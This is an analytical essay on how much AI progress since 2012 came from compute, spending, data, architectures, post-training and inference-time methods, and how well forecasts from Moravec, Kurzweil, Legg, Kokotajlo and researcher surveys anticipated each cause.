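# How much of AI progress since 2012 came from causes that earlier forecasts left out

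## What counts as a cause of progress, and as a forecast that missed it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced a long way since 2012 because of more computing power, more and better data, new neural network designs, and new ways of training models and using them once trained. Forecasters, both during those years and in the decades before, included some of these causes, misjudged the size of others, and left some out entirely. Sorting the causes this way gives a measure of how far ahead forecasters could see, and of how much to trust forecasts made in late 2026.

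### AI in 2012 and in late 2026

Accounts of modern AI usually begin with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in an image-recognition contest in September 2012. A neural network is made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the outputs. AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and its five best guesses left out the right one for 15.3% of the test photographs. The runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher.

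Computers that could sort photographs were still far from understanding them. Three weeks later Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, wrote a blog post about a photograph in which President Obama puts his toe on the scale while an aide weighs himself. As Eversberg (2024) recounts in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, Karpathy asked readers to think of everything a computer would need to know to understand the scene. He wrote in his title that the field was "really, really far away".

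On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

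Results on everyday software work follow the same trend, but they are noisier. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that one of Anthropic's early-2026 models succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours, compared with five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models lag behind on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

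### Five causes

Hardware and spending together determine how many calculations a developer can afford. AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards that cost $500 each. Leading models now train for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Cheaper chips and bigger budgets both increase the number of calculations, but a forecaster can predict one correctly and still be badly wrong about the other.

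Data are the examples a network learns from. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, while today's models train on billions or trillions of examples. Quality also matters, so developers filter their data, remove duplicates and add synthetic examples generated by other programs.

A network's design determines how its units connect. The standard design for language used to be the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in order and carries a memory forward. Today's language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It relies instead on "attention", a mechanism that weighs how much each part of the input matters for interpreting every other part.

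Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text or other data. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that people prefer. A later form of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

The fifth cause is what people do with a model after training, such as asking it to think step by step, connecting it to a web browser, or having it write many answers and pick the best. Reasoning models draw on both this cause and the previous one, because post-training teaches them to work through a problem at length, which takes more computation per answer. Bengio and colleagues judge that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from these two causes.

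The five factors have causes of their own, and one is that AI now speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI does some of the research. AI speeds up progress by producing better designs, data and training methods, which the five factors already cover, so listing it as a sixth would count the same gain twice.

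### A common unit

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that its training uses. For a language model with N parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and D tokens of training text (words or pieces of words), training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the token through the network and about four more to correct the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A similar count for AlexNet gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) put the frontier models of their time at about 10²⁵, or roughly 20 million times AlexNet's total.

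Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a newer model reaches an older model's score with a tenth of the FLOP, algorithms have improved 10-fold. The name is a little misleading because, as Ho and colleagues concede, their method cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Either one reduces the data needed for a given score. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the measured gain. So more data counts towards training compute, through D, while better data usually counts as algorithmic progress.

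Effective compute joins the two measures. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. Ho and colleagues define it by letting the model and its data count for more with each year Y after the reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here a and b are yearly growth rates that the researchers estimate from data. Multiplying the two quantities gives an effective compute of C · e^((a + b)(Y − Y₀)). The formula assumes that the gain depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's essayist, who worked on the estimate, calls that assumption clearly false.

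This version of effective compute also leaves out most of the last two causes, because it covers pretraining only. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, bring those causes into the same currency with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. Their calculation has four steps:

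1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model matches an ordinary one with five times the training compute on a test, the gain on that test is 5. The gain may differ on other tests. A calculator can help a model as much as a large increase in training compute would in arithmetic and not help at all in translation, whereas extra training compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks.

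### Calculating the share that a forecast missed

Gains from separate causes multiply, so it is hard to say what portion of the total each one supplied. Their logarithms add, so we can define a cause's log share as the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The share is the same in any base, but base 10 is convenient because it counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ho and colleagues use this method to compare a 7-fold gain from the transformer with a 20,000-fold gain from all algorithms, which gives the transformer a log share of about 20%.

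Suppose training compute grows 100-fold over some period and algorithms improve 10-fold, so effective compute grows 1,000-fold. A forecaster correctly predicted the growth in compute but expected algorithms to improve only 2-fold.

| | Actual growth | Forecast growth | Unforeseen factor | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100-fold | 100-fold | none | 0% |
| Algorithms | 10-fold | 2-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
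| Effective compute | 1,000-fold | 200-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

The unforeseen part is 10 ÷ 2, or 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is 23% of the total 1,000-fold progress (log 5 ÷ log 1,000 = 0.7 ÷ 3), but 70% of algorithmic progress alone, which was 10-fold. The percentage of progress that a forecast missed therefore means little unless the denominator is given.

The error can also be measured in years. If the 1,000-fold gain took ten years at a steady rate, it would have taken 13 years at the forecaster's slower rate. An ability that depended on that much effective compute would therefore arrive three years earlier than forecast.

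The gains from real causes do not multiply this neatly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a set of improvements to language models one at a time and then all together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. Crediting each improvement with its separate gain would therefore give shares that add up to about 150%.

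Credit is harder to divide when the value of an improvement changes with the amount of training compute. Suppose a new design is worth 2-fold on a small computing budget and 20-fold on a budget 100 times larger. Moving from the old design on the small budget to the new design on the large one multiplies effective compute by 2,000. Counting the design change first credits it with a factor of 2, or 9% of the gain on a log scale, while counting the compute increase first credits the design with a factor of 20, or 39%. Averaging over the possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value, gives 24%, but this average is a convention for dividing a joint effect and doesn't establish how much each cause contributed. RLHF and reasoning training are a likely example. According to Epoch AI's essay, they would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model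 of 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Foreseen, mis-sized and absent

A cause is *foreseen* by a forecast that names it with about the right size, *mis-sized* by one that names it with the wrong size, and *absent* from one that does not name it. The same cause can therefore be foreseen in one forecast and absent from another of the same year.

Naming a cause is easier than estimating its size. Anyone in 2012 could have written that algorithms would improve, but to predict a date, a forecaster needs a rate of improvement, and an error in that rate compounds every year. A forecast that mentions better algorithms but holds them constant in its calculation counts as mis-sized, because it in effect gives them a factor of one. Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2020 model of AI timelines did include a rate for algorithms. Its median date was around 2050, and Epoch AI's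 essay cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that too low a rate may have made this more than a decade too late. Post-training and methods of use are better candidates for the label "absent", since Davidson and colleagues found as late as 2023 that the forecasting literature had given them little attention.

There is no natural boundary between a cause that a forecast foresaw and one whose size it got wrong, because the same error matters more for a cause that grew less. On a logarithmic scale, a 2-fold error is 15% of the growth of a cause that grew 100-fold, but half the growth of one that grew 4-fold.

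The boundary between mis-sized and absent causes is worse, because it depends on how the causes are described. No forecast from 2012 named the transformer, which was five years away, but some included a general term for better algorithms. Suppose that, in the worked example, a single invention supplied 5-fold of the 10-fold improvement in algorithms and many small refinements supplied the other 2-fold. A second forecaster predicted a 10-fold improvement from algorithms in general. If the cause is "algorithms", this forecaster missed nothing. If the causes are "the invention" and "the refinements", the invention is absent and the forecaster missed 23%, even though the forecast and the history are the same. Describing causes more finely can raise the share of advances since 2012 that count as unforeseen from almost none to all.

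The coarse reading is reasonable if progress comes from a great many small improvements. A general term can then capture the total gain without a list of inventions, just as a life insurer with many customers can predict next year's deaths without knowing who will die. If two or three discoveries supply most of the progress, a forecast that came out right owed a good deal to luck in their timing. Which of these describes AI is an empirical question, and the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues bear on it. They also show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older model chosen for comparison. The same run of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another, so a general term needs a stated baseline before anyone can check it.

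A workable rule is to judge a forecast at the level of detail at which it gave numbers. If it gave a single rate of improvement for all algorithms, the test is whether that rate was right, and failing to name the transformer doesn't count as an error. Whether the forecaster expected a new network design is worth recording separately, because it helps show how they reasoned.

The reasoning matters because a forecast can get a date right for the wrong reason. A third forecaster might have expected compute to grow 500-fold and algorithms to improve 2-fold. The product is 1,000, which matches what happened, so the predicted date is right even though the figure for compute was 5 times too high and the figure for algorithms 5 times too low. Errors can also cancel between the forecast of effective compute and the estimate of how much of it an ability requires. Someone who expected 200-fold growth,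 and thought that would be enough for a task that really needed 1,000-fold, would also name the right year. Neither forecaster has earned much trust about the next decade, when growth in compute may slow while algorithms keep their pace, so that the two mistakes no longer offset each other.

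## What forecasts written between 1988 and 2021 expected to drive progress

The best-known early forecasters of human-level AI based their predictions on the falling price of computing and expected the software to follow. Later forecasters paid more attention to learning algorithms, and by 2020 they could base their predictions on working language models.

### Forecasts from the price of computing

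Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain, then extended the historical fall in computing costs until such a computer became cheap. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

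10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina, 10⁹ instructions per second, to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec had made a similar forecast in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that his 1988 estimate of the brain's computing speed was ten times lower than his 1998 one, and that he had expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. The 1998 forecast required ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, or 100 times as much computing per dollar. The date hardly changed, because newer data showed costs falling faster than he had thought.

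In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted that robots with cheap computers would start to rival people by 2050. The hardware would not be intelligent by itself, and he expected a growing robotics industry to improve the software in small commercial steps.

Learning was a large part of this plan. Programs that read print or recognised speech had already moved from hand-written rules to learning from examples. Moravec imagined factories where computers up to 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would process large training sets under human supervision, then copy the results into every robot. Developers now do much the same when they train a language model once and serve copies of it to millions of people. But Moravec considered more specialised designs "much superior for robots" and did not expect neural networks to do the learning.

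Moravec was most wrong about spending. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. His own account of the past might have made him more cautious. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, because research groups had used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

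In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked why, if computing power sets the pace, the field shouldn't dismiss most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which the cost of computing halves every year and the field has about $200 million a year to spend. In this model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with $10 million supercomputers have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time. He also thought that few uses would justify spending $10 million a year on one AI.

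Every version of the model has roughly the same total budget, so more computing always means fewer researchers. Companies later avoided this trade-off by raising their budgets, which let them have more of both. At Moravec's rate of improvement, a 100-fold increase in spending adds as much computing as waiting between six and seven years for cheaper hardware.

Hanson also objected that many AI researchers believed their programs lacked knowledge, not speed. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson was right that faster computers alone would not supply the knowledge, and today's language models need enormous amounts of text. But training uses computing power to extract knowledge from that text, which replaces much of the work researchers had expected to do by hand.

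In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg, another commentator, thought that Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could be too low by a factor of 10 or 100. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, even a 100-fold error would delay the predicted date by less than seven years.

A bigger gap is that Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind, but not the amount of computation needed to train one. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, a computer running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second would need about 3,000 years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of frontier models in 2024. One of his factory computers, 1,000 times faster, would need about three years. Developers finish in months because they buy far more hardware than he thought anyone would.

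Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, reasoned similarly but with different numbers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which The Christian Science Monitor reviewed in *'Human' machines* in 1999, he expected scanners to be able to map an entire brain by 2020 to 2025. He also predicted a $1,000 computer with the brain's processing power, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card from 2025, performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second at ordinary precision and about 3 × 10¹⁵ at its lowest precision. Moravec's forecast for a $1,000 machine was therefore about right, and Kurzweil's was at least ten times too high.

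Kurzweil knew that critics doubted the software more than the hardware, and his answer was to reverse-engineer the brain. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, he predicted that within 30 years researchers would have a complete map of the brain and a mathematical model of how each region works. Engineers would then rebuild the brain's methods in computers. He compared the project to the sequencing of the human genome in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), and kept to the plan in a 2005 book. Asked when a working artificial brain would arrive, he said in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013) that he had "consistently said 2029".

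He also expected machines to need an education, as people do. He thought a machine might get through 20 years of it in a few weeks and then share what it had learned with other machines. He was right about the sharing and the need for data, but he greatly underestimated the amount. Today's models train on thousands of times more text than anyone reads in 20 years.

### Algorithms as the open question

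At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year, extended a graph of the fastest supercomputers to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He concluded that computing power would probably no longer stand in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly human abilities across the board. "The main question is whether we can find the right algorithms," he wrote. A supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test in 2022.

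His most likely year for AGI was 2025, his mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he kept the 2025 and 2028 figures but gave a 10% chance that AGI would come after 2050.

Legg expected AGI to combine reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with a learned model of the world that would do the job of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Neuroscientists had found that the brain does something similar to reinforcement learning, and he took this as a strong hint that AGI could too. He guessed that the world model would come within ten years from deep belief networks, which learn several layers of features one after another, or from a few related methods.

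None of the methods on Legg's list became the basis of modern AI, and deep belief networks fell out of use soon after 2012. Other deep neural networks replaced them, so he was right about the general approach but not the specific methods. Reinforcement learning has also become important, although researchers developed it largely without the detailed knowledge of the brain that he was counting on.

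*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described a talk in which Legg predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like designs, and that those with promising results would get access to the supercomputers of the day. AI companies instead built their own machines, with money that no research group had in 2009.

Two works from the middle of the 2010s took the problem apart without attaching a date to it. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

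rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Because these terms are so broad, they cover every later cause of progress, but the formula cannot predict anything until someone supplies their values. Brundage (2015) noted in *Modeling Progress in AI* that such work also tends to start from a machine that is already about as capable as a person. It explains less about how AI would reach that level.

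Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, wanted theories of AI progress that people could test. He listed four ways in which hardware and algorithms interact:

1. Faster hardware lets a given algorithm perform better, for example by training a larger neural network on more data.
2. Better software lets a program use more hardware at once.
3. Improvements to either one let a system do the same task faster.
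4. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

The fourth link makes it hard to divide the credit, because part of the gain from algorithms then comes indirectly from hardware. Brundage did cite an estimate of the direct effects, Katja Grace's 2013 finding that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in several areas of computing. That would make the algorithms' share between a third and a half of the combined contribution.

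He also wanted a model of progress to include the availability of data and the effort of researchers. He proposed discounting a system's progress by how much human help it needed to reach a given level. That makes sense when an engineer adjusts a program by hand, but the proposal includes nothing like RLHF, where human input is part of the method.

### Scale, and what to do with a trained model

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, gave forecasters a working example to reason from. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and a similar design, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that once researchers had a network design that scaled well, they could keep making it larger and training it on more data, and more sophisticated abilities would follow without a string of new breakthroughs.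 Branwen thought that most leading labs had not accepted this and so were spending too little. The essay did not commit to a date, but Ajeya Cotra's model from the same year did give dates, using separate terms for hardware, spending and algorithms.

In *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of the next five years, one year at a time, asking at each step what would plausibly follow. He described much larger transformers that learn from images and video as well as text. In this scenario, companies would be fine-tuning them by 2022, or training them further for purposes such as answering questions or holding an engaging conversation. By 2023 the biggest would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

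After that, he expected size to matter less. In his story, the largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies spend their money getting more out of the models they have. By 2025, the exciting work is in "making them run longer" before they answer. Models write notes to themselves and work in what he called bureaucracies, programs that divide a task among many calls to a model. Reinforcement learning then trains the whole system to act, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

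Kokotajlo also wrote that between 2020 and 2025, better methods of choosing data would cut the compute needed to pretrain a large model 10-fold, and cheaper hardware would cut the price of that compute another 10-fold. A model that cost $1 billion in 2020 would then cost $10 million. He said he had adapted these figures from Cotra's, assuming faster technical progress and slightly less willingness to spend.

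Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected models to learn to act by playing games, in particular Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He called this "totally wrong" because companies had instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and the models trained in 2024 to be smaller than they were.

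Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was with existing technology. By 2021 the transformer was four years old, GPT-3 was on sale, and OpenAI had used human preferences to train a model that wrote summaries. Kokotajlo saw which of these would matter and in what order. That was easier than foreseeing them from 1998, but harder than it looks now.

### The forecasts against the causes

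Bostrom, Brundage and Branwen set no dates, which leaves four forecasters to compare. Most of them gave numbers for little besides hardware. Where a forecaster gave no number for a cause, the label depends on whether they gave it roughly the role it went on to play. The labels apply only to the works discussed here.

| | Moravec, 1988 and 1998 | Kurzweil, 1999 to 2005 | Legg, 2009 to 2011 | Kokotajlo, 2021 |
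|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Cheap brain-scale computers by 2030, rivals to human intelligence by 2050 | Human-level AI in 2029 | AGI most likely in 2025, mean 2028 | Useful AI assistants in 2026 |
| Hardware | Foreseen | Mis-sized: too fast | Foreseen | Mis-sized: chip factories too early |
| Spending | Mis-sized: no supercomputers for AI | Absent | Mis-sized: shared supercomputers | Mis-sized: training runs stop growing |
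| Data | Foreseen: large training sets | Mis-sized: a human education | Absent | Foreseen: images, video and better selection |
| Learning algorithms | Mis-sized: little role for neural networks | Mis-sized: methods copied from the brain | Foreseen: deep networks and reinforcement learning | Mis-sized: right design, gains too small |
| Feedback from people | Absent | Absent | Absent | Foreseen: fine-tuned chatbots |
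| Computation at the time of use | Mis-sized: a fixed requirement | Mis-sized: a fixed requirement | Absent | Foreseen: longer runs before answering |

Some of these labels are debatable. Moravec mentioned "careful human supervision" of training, which could generously be counted as feedback from people. He also knew that chess computers had improved largely by using more computation at the time of use, to examine more moves during a game, but he treated running speed as a threshold for intelligence in general. Kokotajlo's 10-fold gain from better methods looks low compared with most later estimates, although those estimates have problems too.

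Higher spending is the only cause that nobody foresaw. It needed no scientific discovery, and a forecaster in 1998 could have worked out what a $1 billion computer would do, but it was hard to see why anyone would pay for one. Companies became willing to spend more because earlier models had worked and had begun to earn money, so a forecaster had to be right about the technology first to predict the spending. Even Kokotajlo, who expected revenue to cover training costs by about 2023, thought training runs would stop growing soon afterwards.

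Only the 2021 forecast includes human feedback and computation at the time of use. Earlier forecasts may have left them out because, if such methods do little for small models, as Epoch AI's essay suggested, they became worth considering only after pretraining had produced models that could benefit from them. Moravec could forecast hardware progress earlier by extrapolating from a century of prices.

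### Computer Go

Forecasts about the board game Go are easier to check than forecasts about AGI, because everyone can agree on when a computer beat the best players. Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) predicted that a machine using the same method would play Go at world-champion level within ten years.

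The method was brute force, checking an enormous number of possible sequences of moves. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Hsu had a "gut feeling" that a trillion a second, or 5,000 times as many, would be enough for Go.

He was right about the date. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. But AlphaGo combined a search with two deep neural networks instead of using brute force, which *AlphaGo* (Google, 2016) said had no chance in Go. The networks learned from human games and from games AlphaGo played against itself. One suggested promising moves, and the other estimated who was winning. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

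Other forecasts came closer to the methods that worked. In 1997 the Go programmer David Fotland called brute force worthless for the game and said that a program would have to play "smart like a person", meaning that it would have to recognise patterns. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a Numenware blog post replying to Hsu's article, called Monte Carlo search the most promising approach. In this method, a program plays out many partly random games from a position and favours the moves that tend to win. By August 2009 Fuego, a program of this kind, was holding its own against a top professional, as its developers recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2014). AlphaGo's search grew out of this work, and its networks recognised patterns, as Fotland had said a program would need to do.

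Understanding Go did not help people predict when a computer would win at it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go player, thought a computer victory might take a hundred years. Google wrote that when AlphaGo appeared, experts had expected such a victory to be at least ten years away. Hsu predicted the date more accurately than they did, although he was less accurate about how computers would win.

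Luck explains some of this. When many people make guesses ranging from ten years to a hundred, somebody will be close. Nobody built Hsu's machine, so we also don't know whether it would have won by 2017. But a forecast based on hardware can also be right despite a mistake about methods, because cheaper computing helps every method that can use it. Hsu expected it to make deeper search possible, but it made it possible to train neural networks instead. A forecaster who relies on the price of computing is in effect assuming that at least one method will work.

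Two people who agreed about the date for Go could still have given very different forecasts for language in 2017. Someone who mistakenly thought that brute force had beaten Go would have had no reason to expect rapid progress in translation or conversation, where there is no list of legal moves to search. Crediting the learned networks would have given them a reason to expect that progress, and their forecast would have been more useful.

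Kurzweil based his forecast date on the price of computing and expected that reverse-engineering the brain would provide the method by then. The detailed brain scans and models of each region that he was waiting for contributed very little to the progress that followed. Neural networks do draw on neuroscience, but on ideas that were decades old by 2012. Their inventors took the idea of simple connected units from the brain, and early research on vision in cats influenced the kind of network that AlexNet used.

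His date, unlike Hsu's, is still ahead. If human-level AI does arrive around 2029, two of his mistakes will have offset each other. The computing that $1,000 buys has fallen well short of his forecast, but companies have spent so much more than $1,000 that the shortfall hasn't held them back. Legg's mean of 2028 is also still ahead, and he has not moved far from it. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an article in The Decoder, reported that he saw a 50% chance by 2028 of an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

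### The forecasts that people forget

Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and Kokotajlo are well known partly because their forecasts have aged well. Thousands of other people made predictions about AI between 1988 and 2021, so a list of the most famous forecasts will make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they were.

Many of their contemporaries expected something else. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. According to Moravec, many experienced researchers in 1998 thought intelligent machines were a few centuries away. Legg's readers challenged him in 2009. Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window when others disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg said the few people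 he had asked gave estimates close to his own, but conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample.

Doubts about neural networks continued after the networks began winning contests. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten limits of deep learning and suggested it might be nearing a wall. He argued that networks would need other methods too, such as explicit rules and symbols. OpenAI released the first GPT model five months later. Today's models use tools of the kind Marcus favoured, including calculators and proof checkers, but most of the improvement after 2018 came from training larger networks more, where he expected progress to slow.

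Optimists made mistakes as well. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI before 2026. He thought far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction. This is his impression rather than a count, and he has an obvious interest in the result.

Selection distorts some parts of the table more than others. These forecasts became famous mainly for their dates, so their good dates are weak evidence of how well forecasters do in general, and the "foreseen" labels probably make the field look better than it was. Selection is less likely to explain the gaps. If some of the most successful forecasters before 2012 left out feedback from people and misjudged spending, the average forecaster is unlikely to have done better. Somebody obscure may have described RLHF in 1995, so the table shows only what influential forecasters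 missed. Surveys avoid part of this problem, because they record what a whole group of researchers expects before anyone knows whose forecast will look good.

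## What AI researchers said in surveys about the causes of progress

Most surveys of AI researchers ask only when AI will reach certain milestones. A few have also asked what would drive progress or had driven it so far.

### Methods that researchers expected to matter

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of about 550 people, of whom 170 replied. It ran between November 2012 and May 2013, just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The first question was which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

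| Approach | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a physical body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knew yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |

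The three most popular approaches all start from the study of the mind or brain, as Kurzweil's and Legg's plans did. (An integrated cognitive architecture is a program that combines memory, planning and other mental functions in one design.) These approaches contributed little to the progress that followed. Neural networks, hardware and data, which had just produced AlexNet, were nearly as popular. Researchers were therefore aware of three of the main causes in 2012, but fewer than half of respondents chose each one.

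The percentages add up to about 470%, so respondents ticked about 4.7 options on average. A tick meant that an approach was worth including, but did not show how much it would contribute. The list had no option for reinforcement learning or higher spending.

Müller and Bostrom did not attach much importance to the options, which they called an "eclectic mix". They asked the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would involve before giving a date for it. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured particular approaches gave later dates, but found no relevant correlation.

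Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, drawn from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference on AGI. This objection affects the answers about approaches less than the answers about dates, because the groups mostly agreed about approaches. The exception was whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited authors selected.

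Careless answers are a bigger worry. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only two answered "never" when asked for the year by which the machine would have a 10% chance of existing. Most of the 30 must have misread one of the questions or changed their minds within a few minutes.

### Expectations about computing power

By 2018 OpenAI had published a graph showing that the compute used to train leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over six years. That summer, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee showed the graph to people at three AI conferences as part of a survey, which 164 of them completed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the respondents' combined probability of the trend lasting ten more years was above 75%.

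Taken literally, this was impossible. Ten years of doubling every 3.5 months comes to

2^(120 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

or a 20-billion-fold increase. Even if computing became 100 times cheaper, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost $200 trillion in 2028, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Respondents probably meant only that compute would keep growing very fast, which it did, although the average from AlexNet to the frontier models of 2024 was a doubling about every six months. On a literal reading their forecast was mis-sized, and too high, whereas Moravec and Kokotajlo had expected too little growth.

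Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also asked how much AI progress would speed up if every researcher had unlimited computing power. Just over half (51.2%) thought the pace would at least double, and the rest expected a smaller effect. These answers are compatible with the first forecast if researchers expected compute to grow enormously but thought a shortage of ideas was limiting progress. Someone with that view would have foreseen the growth of compute and still been surprised by GPT-3, which improved on GPT-2 mainly by being larger.

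### Progress with half as much of each input

In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to measure the causes of past progress by surveying researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues developed the questions by interviewing people in the field, as they report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

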